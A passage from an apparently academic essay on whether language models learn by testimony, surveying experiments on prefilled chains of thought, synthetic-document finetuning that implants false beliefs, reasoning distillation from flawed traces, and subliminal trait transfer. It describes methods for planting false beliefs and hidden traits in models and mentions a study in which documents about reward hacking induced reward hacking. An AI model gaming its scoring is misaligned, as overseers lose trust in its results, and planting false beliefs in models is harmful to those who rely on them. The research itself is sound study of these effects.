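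All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the results don't establish an upper limit for stronger ones. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that the companies selling access to the leading commercial models don't let users prefill the chain of thought. Outside researchers therefore can't easily repeat the test on those models.

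### Whether a model can tell which steps are its own

In all the prefilling experiments, the model receives someone else's words where its own would normally be. Whether this counts as testimony depends on whether the model can distinguish those words from its own, since you can't take someone's word for something if you think the words are yours.

Napa and colleagues tested four open-weight reasoning models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on questions in science, mathematics and other subjects. They altered half of the models' chains of thought and asked each model whether its reasoning had been changed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The alterations included inserting an irrelevant step, deleting the second half, and replacing everything with another model's reasoning about the same problem.

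Even when the prompt warned them that someone might have changed the text, the models usually did only slightly better than chance, and often not significantly better. Without a warning they did no better than chance. Replacing the whole chain of thought with another model's was about as hard to notice as the other changes. The models were about as good at judging alterations to other models' reasoning as to their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that when models do notice a change, they are spotting something odd in the text rather than recognising that it isn't theirs.

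The same explanation fits another of their results. When they told the models that one step had been inserted and asked which, the models found it between 42.5 and 89.5% of the time on one set of questions. The models almost never located a reworded step or the place where a step was missing. A model can spot an irrelevant inserted step without remembering the original reasoning, but it has to remember the original to spot a reworded one.

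In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) altered the answers of 19 open-weight models as they were being written. Whenever a model wrote "the" in its answer to a simple question, software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "canoe" or "scarf", and the model had to continue from there. Fewer than 0.1% of the answers stated that a word had been substituted. Between 1% and 46% remarked that a word was out of place, depending on the model. When the models explained the odd word, they tended to attribute it to a typo or the user's question, or to call it their own mistake or joke. After "Rowboat" appeared in its answer about the days of the week, one model apologised and said what it had meant to write.

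All 19 models were worse at predicting their next words after a substitution than in a normal answer. This suggests that the text had become strange to them, but it doesn't show that they detected internally that someone else had written part of it and merely failed to report it. Any reader would find it hard to predict what comes after "there are 7 days in canoe week", whoever had written it. Cetoli's models were also fairly small, and the models that judged the answers may have made mistakes, though an error of a few per cent wouldn't change the main result.

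However, Napa and colleagues cite earlier work in which models recognised their own finished answers to a limited extent, and Cetoli cites a study by Jack Lindsey in which models could partly distinguish what they had written from text falsely attributed to them. Models also treat the same words differently depending on where they appear. Yang and colleagues hid harmful requests in otherwise harmless material. When the requests were in the chain of thought, the smallest models were the least likely to comply, but for one family of models the pattern reversed when the requests were in the user's message. So a model may respond to the markers that separate the user's words from its own, even if it can't tell when someone else wrote the text marked as its own.

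If models can't distinguish inserted reasoning from their own, one could conclude that a model's own chain of thought is no better than testimony, because the model relies on its earlier lines just as it would rely on a stranger's. One could also conclude that inserted reasoning isn't testimony to the model at all. The second conclusion seems closer to the truth, because a model that treats the inserted steps as its own doesn't see them as coming from a speaker it could trust or distrust.

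This weakens the prefilling experiments as tests of Hlobil's thesis, because the model may be continuing what it treats as its own reasoning. Burge would object that the reasoning isn't the model's own, because someone else took the earlier steps. He requires a reasoner to retain earlier steps as her own. But this requirement distinguishes continuing one's own reasoning from continuing someone else's only if something in the reasoner differs between the two cases, and in these experiments little seems to differ. A better test of testimony would put the partial solution in the user's message, say who wrote it, and vary how reliable the author is.

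### Whether supplied steps are just more premises

You might object that these experiments don't bear on the thesis, because a model that continues from someone else's steps is reasoning with more premises, which Hlobil's second condition excludes. If a stronger model writes "hexadecimal 66666 is 419,430" and a weaker one uses that number in the next line, the weaker model has taken a fact on trust and reasoned from it, but only the stronger model has made the inference from the hexadecimal number to the decimal one.

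The objection holds in many of these cases. A model that uses a supplied result without checking it is in the same position as the weather listener with the third premise.

But the objection can't be right about all of them, because a model's own intermediate results are also lines of text that it uses later. If using any earlier line meant having another premise, a long derivation would end with hundreds of premises, and nobody would infer a theorem from a few axioms. A reasoner gives up an intermediate result if a premise it depends on turns out to be false, so the result isn't an independent premise.

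The same test works for supplied steps. Suppose the partial solution says there are 24 pencils in the boxes, and the experimenter changes the problem so that there are five boxes instead of four. If the model still uses 24, it was treating that number as a premise in its own right. If it uses 30 instead, it bases the number on how many boxes there are, and it no longer matters who first wrote the number down. Researchers who corrupt a step do the opposite, changing the step and leaving the problem alone. Gao's models gave the right answer after such changes, so they can't have been using the altered numbers as premises. Yang and colleagues' models often followed the mistaken reasoning, so they probably were.

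Changing the problem still doesn't show whether a model has learned to take a step it couldn't take before. Testing that requires a new problem of the same kind, such as converting 77777 after seeing someone convert 66666. The first answer, 419,430, is no use as a premise here, since the new answer is 489,335. A model that gets this right, when it couldn't have done so before, has acquired a method from the supplied reasoning. Li and Goyal tested whether a model could finish a problem whose solution it had been shown, so even their most successful cases don't show whether it could have solved a new one.

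## Experiments in which a model is trained on documents that assert a claim

A claim that a model learns in training can persist across conversations, unlike a claim in a prompt. Researchers usually study such learning with false claims. For example, if a model gives 450°F rather than 350°F as the normal temperature for baking a cake, it almost certainly learned this from the experimenters' documents.

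A model that uses 450°F whenever cakes come up may have accepted what the documents said, as a cook accepts what a recipe book says. Alternatively, thousands of repetitions may have made "450" more probable in text about baking, without anything like acceptance. A cook who accepts the figure can draw other conclusions from it, such as an estimate of her electricity bill. She would have ignored it if the book's first page had said that the recipes were a hoax. Experimenters can test a trained model for both behaviors.

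### How synthetic document finetuning works

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, described the method that most of these experiments use. The work came from Anthropic. They counted a model as believing a claim if it consistently behaves in line with it, and by that standard they could insert all but the most implausible claims. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, built on the method and tested the results in more depth. For the cake claim, their version works as follows:

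1. The researchers write a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which 450°F is the normal temperature, with background, supporting reasons and some consequences.
2. A language model lists kinds of document that could mention this, such as textbooks and news articles, then thinks of specific documents of each kind and writes them. The documents treat the claim as established.
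3. A language model criticises and revises each document.
4. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and train an existing chat model to predict the text.
5. They question the model in ordinary chat, which looks nothing like the documents.

Each synthetic document begins with a short marker that the model sees but doesn't have to predict. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T, training reduces

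L = −Σₜ log Pr(xₜ | marker, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Perhaps only a few of the roughly 500 terms in this sum concern the oven temperature. The others reward the model for predicting the rest of the document.

Slocum and colleagues tried 24 false claims of four kinds, which differ in how strongly the model's earlier training counts against them:

| Kind of claim | Example | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
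| Event after the model's training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Event before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some news reports |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic physics |

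### Using and defending an implanted claim

Slocum and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model well behind today's best. They compared training on documents with two other ways of changing what a model says. One was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that Claude wrote for each claim. The other was AlphaEdit, which directly changes the weights that link a subject to an object, so that, for example, "the best temperature for baking a cake" leads to "450°F".

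They first tested whether the model would use the claim when nobody mentioned it. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each answer matched the false claim or the truth. Both the prompt and the documents usually led the model to use the false claim, though less reliably when it was egregiously false. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the others, as you might expect if the model had learned little more than a link between two phrases.

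The variety of the documents also mattered. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different instructions they used to generate them. Models trained only on paraphrases of the universe context did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse at using the claim in distant contexts.

The researchers then tested whether the models would abandon the claim when challenged. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Claims implanted by documents mostly survived, except for some egregiously false ones, while models that had received the claim in a prompt often abandoned it. Reasoning for longer also made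 little difference. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, wrote up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering, and switched between the false and the true version in at most 10% of cases.

This persistence makes the implanted claim resemble the rest of the model's knowledge, but it isn't good evidence that the model believed the claim on anyone's testimony. If you believed that the bridge was closed only because your colleague said so, you should become less sure when you learn that somebody recently told you something false.

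The egregious claims produced less consistent behaviour. A model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but, when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, correctly called it false. It would be hard to predict both answers from Smolin and Wilder's single number for a model's degree of belief. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, which replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results, concludes that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs. That description fits the gravity example better than the cake example, in which the model gave the wrong temperature under nearly every kind of questioning.

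The probability the model assigned to the false answer before training also predicted how well training instilled the claim, with an r² of nearly 0.6 on most tests. This fits both explanations, because a sensible listener resists implausible testimony, and a system that only adjusts probabilities needs more training to raise a very low one.

### What the activations add

A model could learn to act as if a claim were true while still representing it as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's activations on 200 general-knowledge questions. When they applied the probes to claims implanted by training on documents, the probes usually classified the false claim as true and the true one as false. But the same happened when the claim was only in the prompt, and those models gave it up under pressure, so a model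 can pass this test without holding the claim firmly.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the events dated after the model's original training text ended and three of the five dated before.

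The probe can detect an implanted claim without this showing that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe seems to have used how normal a statement looked. It also used features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. One interpretation of the results from this single probe is that the model represents the implanted claims partly as hypotheses. If so, it may be closer to entertaining them than to judging them true, in Hlobil's terms.

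### Training a model to believe its prompt

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to get the effects of training on documents without retraining the model for every claim. They put a claim in a labelled slot at the start of the prompt, followed it with a document that assumed the claim, and trained the model to predict the document. They did this for thousands of claims, then put a new claim in the slot. If the method works, the model has learned to believe whatever the slot contains.

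An answer counted as showing belief only if it acted on the claim and never mentioned the slot or the prompt. On simple questions about new claims, the original Qwen3-8B met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

This standard is strange for testimony. Someone who says "my colleague tells me the bridge is closed" and takes the other road has accepted what she heard, but Sutradhar and Roger would count her as a failure. In a separate test, the original model acted on the claim in 30% of its answers, but did so without naming the source in only 8%. The standard is strict because a model that writes "the provided facts state" may be treating the claim as an instruction. But some of the improvement may come from models no longer naming their source, rather than believing the claim more. This is especially likely in a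 further version, where the researchers rewarded the model for acting on the claim and never citing the source.

They therefore also looked at the activations. For an activation h at layer l, they estimated which words it was pushing the model towards:

word scores = U · norm(J_l h)

Here J_l is a matrix that converts the activations of layer l into those of the last layer, norm rescales the result, and U converts last-layer activations into scores for words, as the model normally does. The experiment measured how strongly these scores favored words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" while the model processed an answer that assumed the claim was true.

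The original model often produced these words when its prompt contained a false claim. A model trained on documents about that claim rarely produced them for it, but still did for other false claims. The model trained to use the slot rarely produced them, even for claims that were not in its training. So the training seems to have done more than stop the model from mentioning its source.

The model's beliefs were still weaker than those from training on documents about a single claim. It backed down more often when a user twice insisted that the claim was wrong. It also did worse with events dated after its original training text ended, because it tended to attribute them to the prompt.

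The learning rate, which is the step size η in the update formula, also affected the results. At a rate of 0.00006, the models asserted the false claims only when the claims were in the slot. At two or four times that rate, they also asserted them without the slot. The documents were the same, so the models had no more reason to believe the claims at the higher rates. This supports the view that the text acts as a cause rather than as something the model accepts, although how firmly a person remembers what she hears also depends on things other than reasons, such as tiredness.

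### Side effects of repetition

Training a model on 40,000 documents about one subject makes it more likely to bring up that subject, whether or not it believes the claim in the documents. In one of Slocum and colleagues' examples, the documents stated that Relyvrio, a drug for the disease ALS, had excellent trial results and won unanimous approval. When a user asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy, the trained model brought up Relyvrio.

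The researchers also asked models which false claim they had recently been trained on. Some named the implanted claim, but they named it about as often when asked which true claim they had recently learned. They named it because training had made it prominent, not because they secretly knew it was false.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in the activations, which simple tools can use to identify the subject. Slocum and colleagues found such biases even when a trained model was processing unrelated web text. The marker and the added web pages greatly reduced how often models brought up the subject unprompted but did little to weaken the belief, which counts against explaining the belief as merely an effect of the subject's prominence.

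Sutradhar and Roger report a stranger side effect. They gave models the question "Is Hogwarts real or fictional?" and others like it, and measured p(e), the probability that the model would call the thing e real. They then calculated

separation = average p(e) for 24 real things − average p(e) for 24 fictional things

A separation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model can't tell them apart. Models trained on documents about a single false claim lost much of this ability, while the model trained to use the slot kept most of it. The documents must have changed more than one belief, because believing a wrong oven temperature doesn't make someone less sure that Hogwarts is fictional.

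### Reversals and facts that need combining

A person who learns that Russ is married to Hay can tell you who Hay is married to. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that language models often can't make this kind of reversal, a failure they named the reversal curse. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" lowers

−log Pr("Hay" | "Russ is married to")

but this contains no term for the probability of "Russ" after "Hay is married to". Other researchers have since found the same failure in facts that models learned in their original training. It is some of the best evidence for the repetition explanation, because anybody who had accepted the statement and understood marriage could answer the reversed question.

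Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models can combine two facts that they learned separately. For example:

Fact 1: Russ is married to Hay.

Fact 2: Hay was born in Showing.

Question: In which city was Russ's spouse born?

The people and their biographies are fictional, so the model can't already have learned the answer. If it is allowed to write out its steps, it can write "Hay", which then becomes part of its input, and then recall where Hay was born. If it has to answer with only the city, both steps have to happen in its activations, with one layer retrieving Hay and a later layer using Hay to retrieve Showing.

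Balesni and colleagues created 693 such triples, each consisting of a person, their spouse and the spouse's birthplace. They trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on both facts in every triple, phrasing each question and answer in 30 ways so that the models would learn the fact rather than one wording of it. For 450 of the triples, they also trained the models on the question that combined the two facts, with and without the reasoning steps. They used the other 243 to test whether the models could now combine facts themselves.

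All four models recalled the separate facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. Without the steps, they did no better than chance. One possible reason is that the model stored the facts in the wrong order. For example, if it retrieves the name Hay in layer 20 but stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it retrieves the name too late to look up the birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, so this problem alone would predict an accuracy of around 50%. Training only the lower layers on the first kind of fact and only the middle layers on the second forced the right order, but the model still failed.

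A model did better when one of the facts came from its original training. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, for instance, and asked who created that person's favourite language. The model knew more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. Perfect combination would therefore give an accuracy of about

0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 0.64

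The model got about 20% right without writing out any steps. This is less than a third of what was possible but well above chance, and shortcuts couldn't explain it because the people were invented. Balesni and colleagues suggest that combining two new facts is harder because the model learns to produce "Hay" at the end of one fact and to start from "Hay" in the other, and it may represent Hay differently in each role. They don't explain why Scala is easier, but perhaps it is because the model has already seen Scala in many roles.

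Models also did better than chance when both new facts were either in the same training document or in the prompt. The prompt result is more informative because, in a shared training document, Russ comes before Showing, so training can link the two directly without the model using the fact about Hay.

When the model writes out its steps, its answers are ordinary inferences from premises taken on trust, which Hlobil allows. The answers without written steps raise doubts about whether the model fully believes the premises, because it is odd to say that it does if it can't combine them immediately. But people also need a moment for such questions, and they can usually answer them without speaking.

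These failures seem to conflict with the bakery budgets, where trained models did draw consequences from an implanted claim. One likely reason for the difference is that Slocum and colleagues let the models write at length, so the models could work in steps. Another is that the documents may have already stated many of the consequences, since the universe context included some. In one test, a model that had learned a false claim about Fibonacci ratios in financial markets had to improve a trading program. It proposed modelling those ratios, which may have been its own application of the claim. But it also cited 2018 research by a Dr Elena Marconi, whom the universe context had invented, so it was recalling that citation from its training.

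To separate the two, an experimenter has to measure consequences that the documents don't mention. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* did this with probes. If a model learns that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025, it should also become more confident that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026, but no more confident in unrelated claims. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model shifted its related beliefs in the right direction, but its unrelated beliefs moved as well. The 8-billion-parameter version mostly left unrelated beliefs alone but didn't always update the related ones much. Betz and Richardson's earlier models had a similar problem, since new beliefs spread properly only after the models trained on their own conclusions.

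*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) found a similar pattern with opinions. Training models on liberal or conservative conversations shifted their answers most on direct political questions and less as the questions became more remote, though it still affected a task about gender bias.

Training a model on documents that assert a claim sometimes changes its behaviour. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on documents about whether Claude tends to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The documents discussed this tendency but contained no examples of it. Training on them could make reward hacking more or less common, depending on their content. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model uses information from its training that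 isn't in the prompt. The results are preliminary, but they are hard to explain by copying alone, since the documents only described the behaviour.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can also affect what a model learns later. They trained two models on documents about values a model should have, with a different statement of those values for each model, then gave both the same further training. The models could still end up with different values. A listener's background beliefs similarly affect what she concludes from a new example, so this result fits somewhat better with the models accepting the documents' claims than with their merely repeating them.

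### Whether the source matters in training

Although the training formula has no term for reliability, training could still teach a model which sources to learn from. Suppose the claims in one newspaper agree with the rest of the training text and the claims in another don't. The model will predict other text better if it uses the first newspaper's claims and ignores the second's. If it learns to do this, a new claim from the first newspaper will later change its answers more than the same claim from the second.

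Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, argue that language models can learn which sources to trust without being told. They call this implicit meta-learning, where meta-learning means learning how to learn. If they are right, who makes a claim can sometimes affect what a model learns from it more than the training formula suggests.

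Slocum and colleagues looked for a related effect and mostly didn't find it. They rewrote their documents so that the claims came from well-known people and institutions, from believable invented ones, or from nobody in particular. Training instilled the claims equally well in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the loss of authority may not have been the cause.

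The two results are compatible. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, every document supported the same claim, so the model never encountered sources that disagreed. A person who saw the same oven temperature in 40,000 documents might also stop caring who wrote the recipe. A fairer test would be to train a model on two sources that contradict each other, one with a good track record and one with a bad one, and see which claim it adopts. Without such track records, the models' insensitivity to famous names is only moderate evidence against acceptance. Ashkinaze and colleagues did, however, find something similar with prompts, where a news site's reliability had almost no effect on how far models revised their answers.

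Sutradhar and Roger included some true claims in the slot during training so that the model wouldn't learn that whatever appeared there was false.

### Documents that say they are false

If a speaker announces that she is about to lie, her listener won't believe the claim on her word. Slocum and colleagues gave models a similar warning in training. They put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying that the document was meant to make language models believe something false. In a second version, the notice also summarised the false claims and pointed out which parts were untrue. A third version called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

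The notices weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. The models could understand the notices, since a model asked whether such a document was trustworthy easily spotted the notice and answered no. Either the model didn't make that assessment during training, or it did and learned the claim anyway.

The researchers also trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of Anthropic's account of synthetic document finetuning before training them on the false documents. This general knowledge of the method did not weaken the models' belief in the false claims.

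The researchers did prevent belief when they trained a model on conversations instead of documents, with an instruction at the start that listed the false claims and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction, the model answered truthfully. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a part but not how it ordinarily answers. Alternatively, the instruction may have made the answers so easy to predict that the model had little left to learn, though that can't be the whole explanation, because the longer notice also summarised the false claims and didn't stop the model from believing the plausible ones. The format also mattered, since adding the same instruction to documents reduced belief but didn't fully prevent it.

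These results are the strongest evidence against acceptance. For plausible claims, the models responded nearly as they had without the notices, even though they had every indication that the author was lying. A listener relying on the author's word would have responded differently. The exception for egregious claims suggests that the models were somewhat sensitive to the warning, but only where their earlier training already contradicted the claim.

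Word frequency alone may not determine what a model learns from such documents. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* reports training the model on documents which said that Qwen3 believes some claim X even though X is false. Afterwards, the model acted as if it believed X only when the prompt identified it as Qwen3. The effect was smaller for beliefs that could harm the user. When the researchers put the same information in the prompt instead of training on it, the model acted as if Qwen3 held the belief but didn't act as if X were true.

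The trained model learned roughly what the documents said, that X is false and that Qwen3 believes X, and then behaved as Qwen3 would. Repetition of X alone doesn't explain this, because it should have led the model to assert X under any name. The result fits the view that a model plays a character, and that the character can acquire a belief from a description of what it believes. A person, by contrast, doesn't come to believe that a bridge is closed by hearing that she wrongly believes it.

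The denial in these documents was part of what they said about X, whereas Slocum and colleagues put their denial at the top of documents that then asserted the claim at length. Training seems to teach a model what a text says about its subject far more readily than what it says about whether it is true. The model does more than repeat the content, since it can use it in new settings. But this falls short of taking someone's word, which requires the listener to care whether the speaker is telling the truth.

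## Experiments in which a model is trained on another system's reasoning

Training text can contain reasoning as well as claims. A developer might train a model on worked solutions to mathematics problems, for example. The model could learn the answers, the inferences that lead to them, or only a habit of writing phrases like "therefore" and "let me check that". If the model also improves on new problems, memorized answers can't explain the improvement, but it is harder to tell whether the model learned the inferences or only the phrases.

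### How a student model learns from a teacher's solutions

Developers call this process distillation of reasoning. A stronger model, the teacher, writes a reasoning trace for each problem, consisting of a chain of thought and an answer. The developers usually discard traces with wrong answers, then train a weaker model, the student, to predict the remaining traces. As with training on documents, this training rewards only predicting the text, so a false step counts as much as a true one.

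During training, the student predicts each step from the teacher's earlier steps, but on a new problem it has to continue from its own. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) explains that small differences in style can then add up until the student is in a situation its training didn't cover. It proposes choosing reasoning traces that are "reachable" as well as correct, meaning that the student could plausibly have written each step itself. However, it is less clear that the student needed the teacher for the more reachable traces.

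Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The trained model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, or from 5 problems to 17. Such traces are long and include false starts, checks and changes of plan. Training on short, tidy solutions instead lowered the score to 13.3%, so worked solutions alone were not enough to produce the improvement.

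Some of the improvement may come from abilities that the student already had. Li and colleagues let untrained students try each problem many times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On one set of olympiad problems, training on traces helped about as much as allowing 2 to 16 attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is

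1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in 8 attempts. It could therefore go from rarely solving the problem to usually solving it just by becoming more consistent. Student models that rarely succeeded even with many attempts also gained little from the traces. This matters for Hlobil's thesis, which requires first that the listener couldn't have made the inference without the testimony. Still, the researchers picked out the model's correct attempt in this comparison, and someone who gets a proof right one time in ten but can't tell which time has not mastered it.

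### False steps and shuffled steps

Li and colleagues then altered 4,618 correct traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. Some alterations changed the steps' content, and others changed how the steps fitted together. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the student on each version.

| Training traces | Average score on four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
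| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Reasoning steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues report an average of 56.7% in the first row, but the four scores average 54.2%. Using the corrected figure, training on traces with wrong answers improved the student's average about three quarters as much as training on correct traces, and training on shuffled traces improved it about a sixth as much. A single AIME problem changes the average by 0.8 points, so the smaller differences don't mean much.

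The student trained on shuffled traces learned to imitate the wording of reasoning. More than 92% of its responses began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. The student trained on steps from other traces would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1". A model can evidently learn the style of reasoning without the ability, and the students trained on wrong answers must have learned something besides the style.

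Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and that the content of individual steps matters very little. The digit experiment gives weaker support to the second half of this than it seems to. A random replacement is the original digit one time in ten. So when the researchers replaced 70% of the digits, the share that remained correct was

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

and each particular wrong digit appeared only 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% of the time. The correct digit was still five times as common as any other, and the student could learn it from the majority. When the researchers replaced every digit, all ten became equally common and the score collapsed. Random mistakes also don't add up to a false claim that a student could accept, because "1 + 1 = 3" in one trace becomes "1 + 1 = 7" in the next. A trace with a wrong final answer may similarly contain a single mistake among dozens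 of good steps.

### Reasoning about a different maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, removed the connection between the reasoning and the problem altogether. They used mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, with a computer program in place of the teacher. The program runs a search method called A*, which keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the cell n with the lowest value of

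f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start to n, and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance from n to the goal. The trace records each cell that the program adds to the list or finishes with. Because A* has exact rules, the researchers could check every step of a student's trace automatically, which is very hard to do for reasoning in ordinary English.

Researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. They trained one model on only the correct path through each maze, and another on the A* trace followed by the path. For a third, they swapped the traces between mazes, so that each maze came with an unrelated maze's trace followed by its own correct path.

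| Training | Mazes like those in training | Mazes with longer corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces and paths | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Swapped traces and paths | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The swapped traces helped as much as the correct ones. When the model trained on them solved a new maze, it first wrote out a search of some other maze, often starting from the wrong cell or walking into walls, and then gave the right path. None of its traces were valid. In a second pair of models, trained on caves, the one trained on swapped traces scored 89.1% and the one trained on correct traces scored 56.2%. When the comparison was repeated from different random starting weights, the scores were 86.8% and 64.9%. But models did worse when only some of the traces were swapped than when none or all were, which Valmeekam and colleagues think suggests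 that consistency matters more than correctness.

It isn't clear why a search of the wrong maze should help. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the text a person reads from the function the same tokens have for the model, which is to carry information from one round of computation to the next. Tokens can serve that function even if their English meaning is irrelevant. A simpler possibility is that any A* trace contains thousands of tokens about which cells are neighbours and how coordinates change from one move to the next, far more than a bare path does. If so, the student did learn from the content of the traces, but it learned about grids in general rather than the particular maze it was given.

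Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on ordinary text. Training on swapped traces raised its score from 1.3% to 98.0%, which is why they call the results largely consistent with the others. But training on paths alone raised it to 99.7%, so the swapped traces contributed nothing. On mazes with longer corridors, the model scored 78.2% after training on paths alone, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones, so traces helped there only when they were about the right maze. The original result may therefore apply mainly to models that start with no knowledge, though the researchers warn that Qwen may have seen such puzzles before.

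### Later tests of wrong reasoning

The finding about wrong answers has held up better than the finding about irrelevant traces. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports an experiment with sampled traces for 3,000 mathematics problems, 22,222 traces with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. Students trained only on the wrong ones still got most of the improvement, and they also scored nearly the same as students trained on the correct ones in science, coding and general reasoning. In *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), students trained on all of a teacher's traces did better than students trained only on those with correct answers. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Lippmann and Yang, in which training on traces with the right style and the wrong answer gave better results than no training, but training on correct traces gave the best results.

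The content of a trace does matter in arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) removed everything except numbers and symbols from traces for problems such as multiplication, with little effect on performance, which depended on the intermediate results. This is compatible with the maze results if a small model can find a path without its written search but can't multiply two long numbers without writing down the partial products. The parts of a trace that the student uses to get the answer have to be correct.

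### What the student can't have accepted

These results count against the view that a student model acquires inferences by accepting what its teacher wrote. A student that believed its teacher would be worse off after reading 25,778 arguments for wrong conclusions. In the maze experiment, accepting the trace would have meant believing in walls that weren't there. If the students had been relying on the teacher, the teacher's accuracy should have mattered much more.

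These results are equally hard to reconcile with the view that the student acquires only a manner of speaking, because it solves new problems that it couldn't reliably solve before. Training on shuffled traces teaches the student only the manner, and this improves its problem-solving very little. So the student gained an ability from text that stated inferences, but not by accepting those inferences.

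Someone who believes in transmission could reply that the student accepted a method rather than the individual steps. A pupil can learn long division from a teacher who keeps making different slips, because the method stays the same throughout. Li and colleagues' results fit this well, since shuffling the steps destroys the method while scattered errors leave it intact. A teacher who always made the same mistake would be a better test. The experiments with false documents suggest that the student would learn the mistake too, since the same false claim appeared thousands of times in those experiments. However, the maze models trained from scratch don't fit the reply, because they never saw the method succeed on the maze they were given.

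The sceptic can cite the comparison with repeated attempts and say that training only made existing abilities more reliable. That is plausible for a model like Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics. It can't be true of the maze models, which began with random weights and learned very little from paths alone. But the traces used to train the maze models needn't have been about the problem, so the two sets of results can't simply be combined to show that a model acquired a new ability from reasoning that it understood.

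### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student can also acquire things from a teacher's text that the text doesn't mention. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect that they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers, such as 378, 232, 489.
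2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student may now answer "cat" far more often than before. Other traits, including abilities, can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated questions. A student trained on those answers counted letters better than a control student, which scored 26.6%, but still far worse than the teacher.

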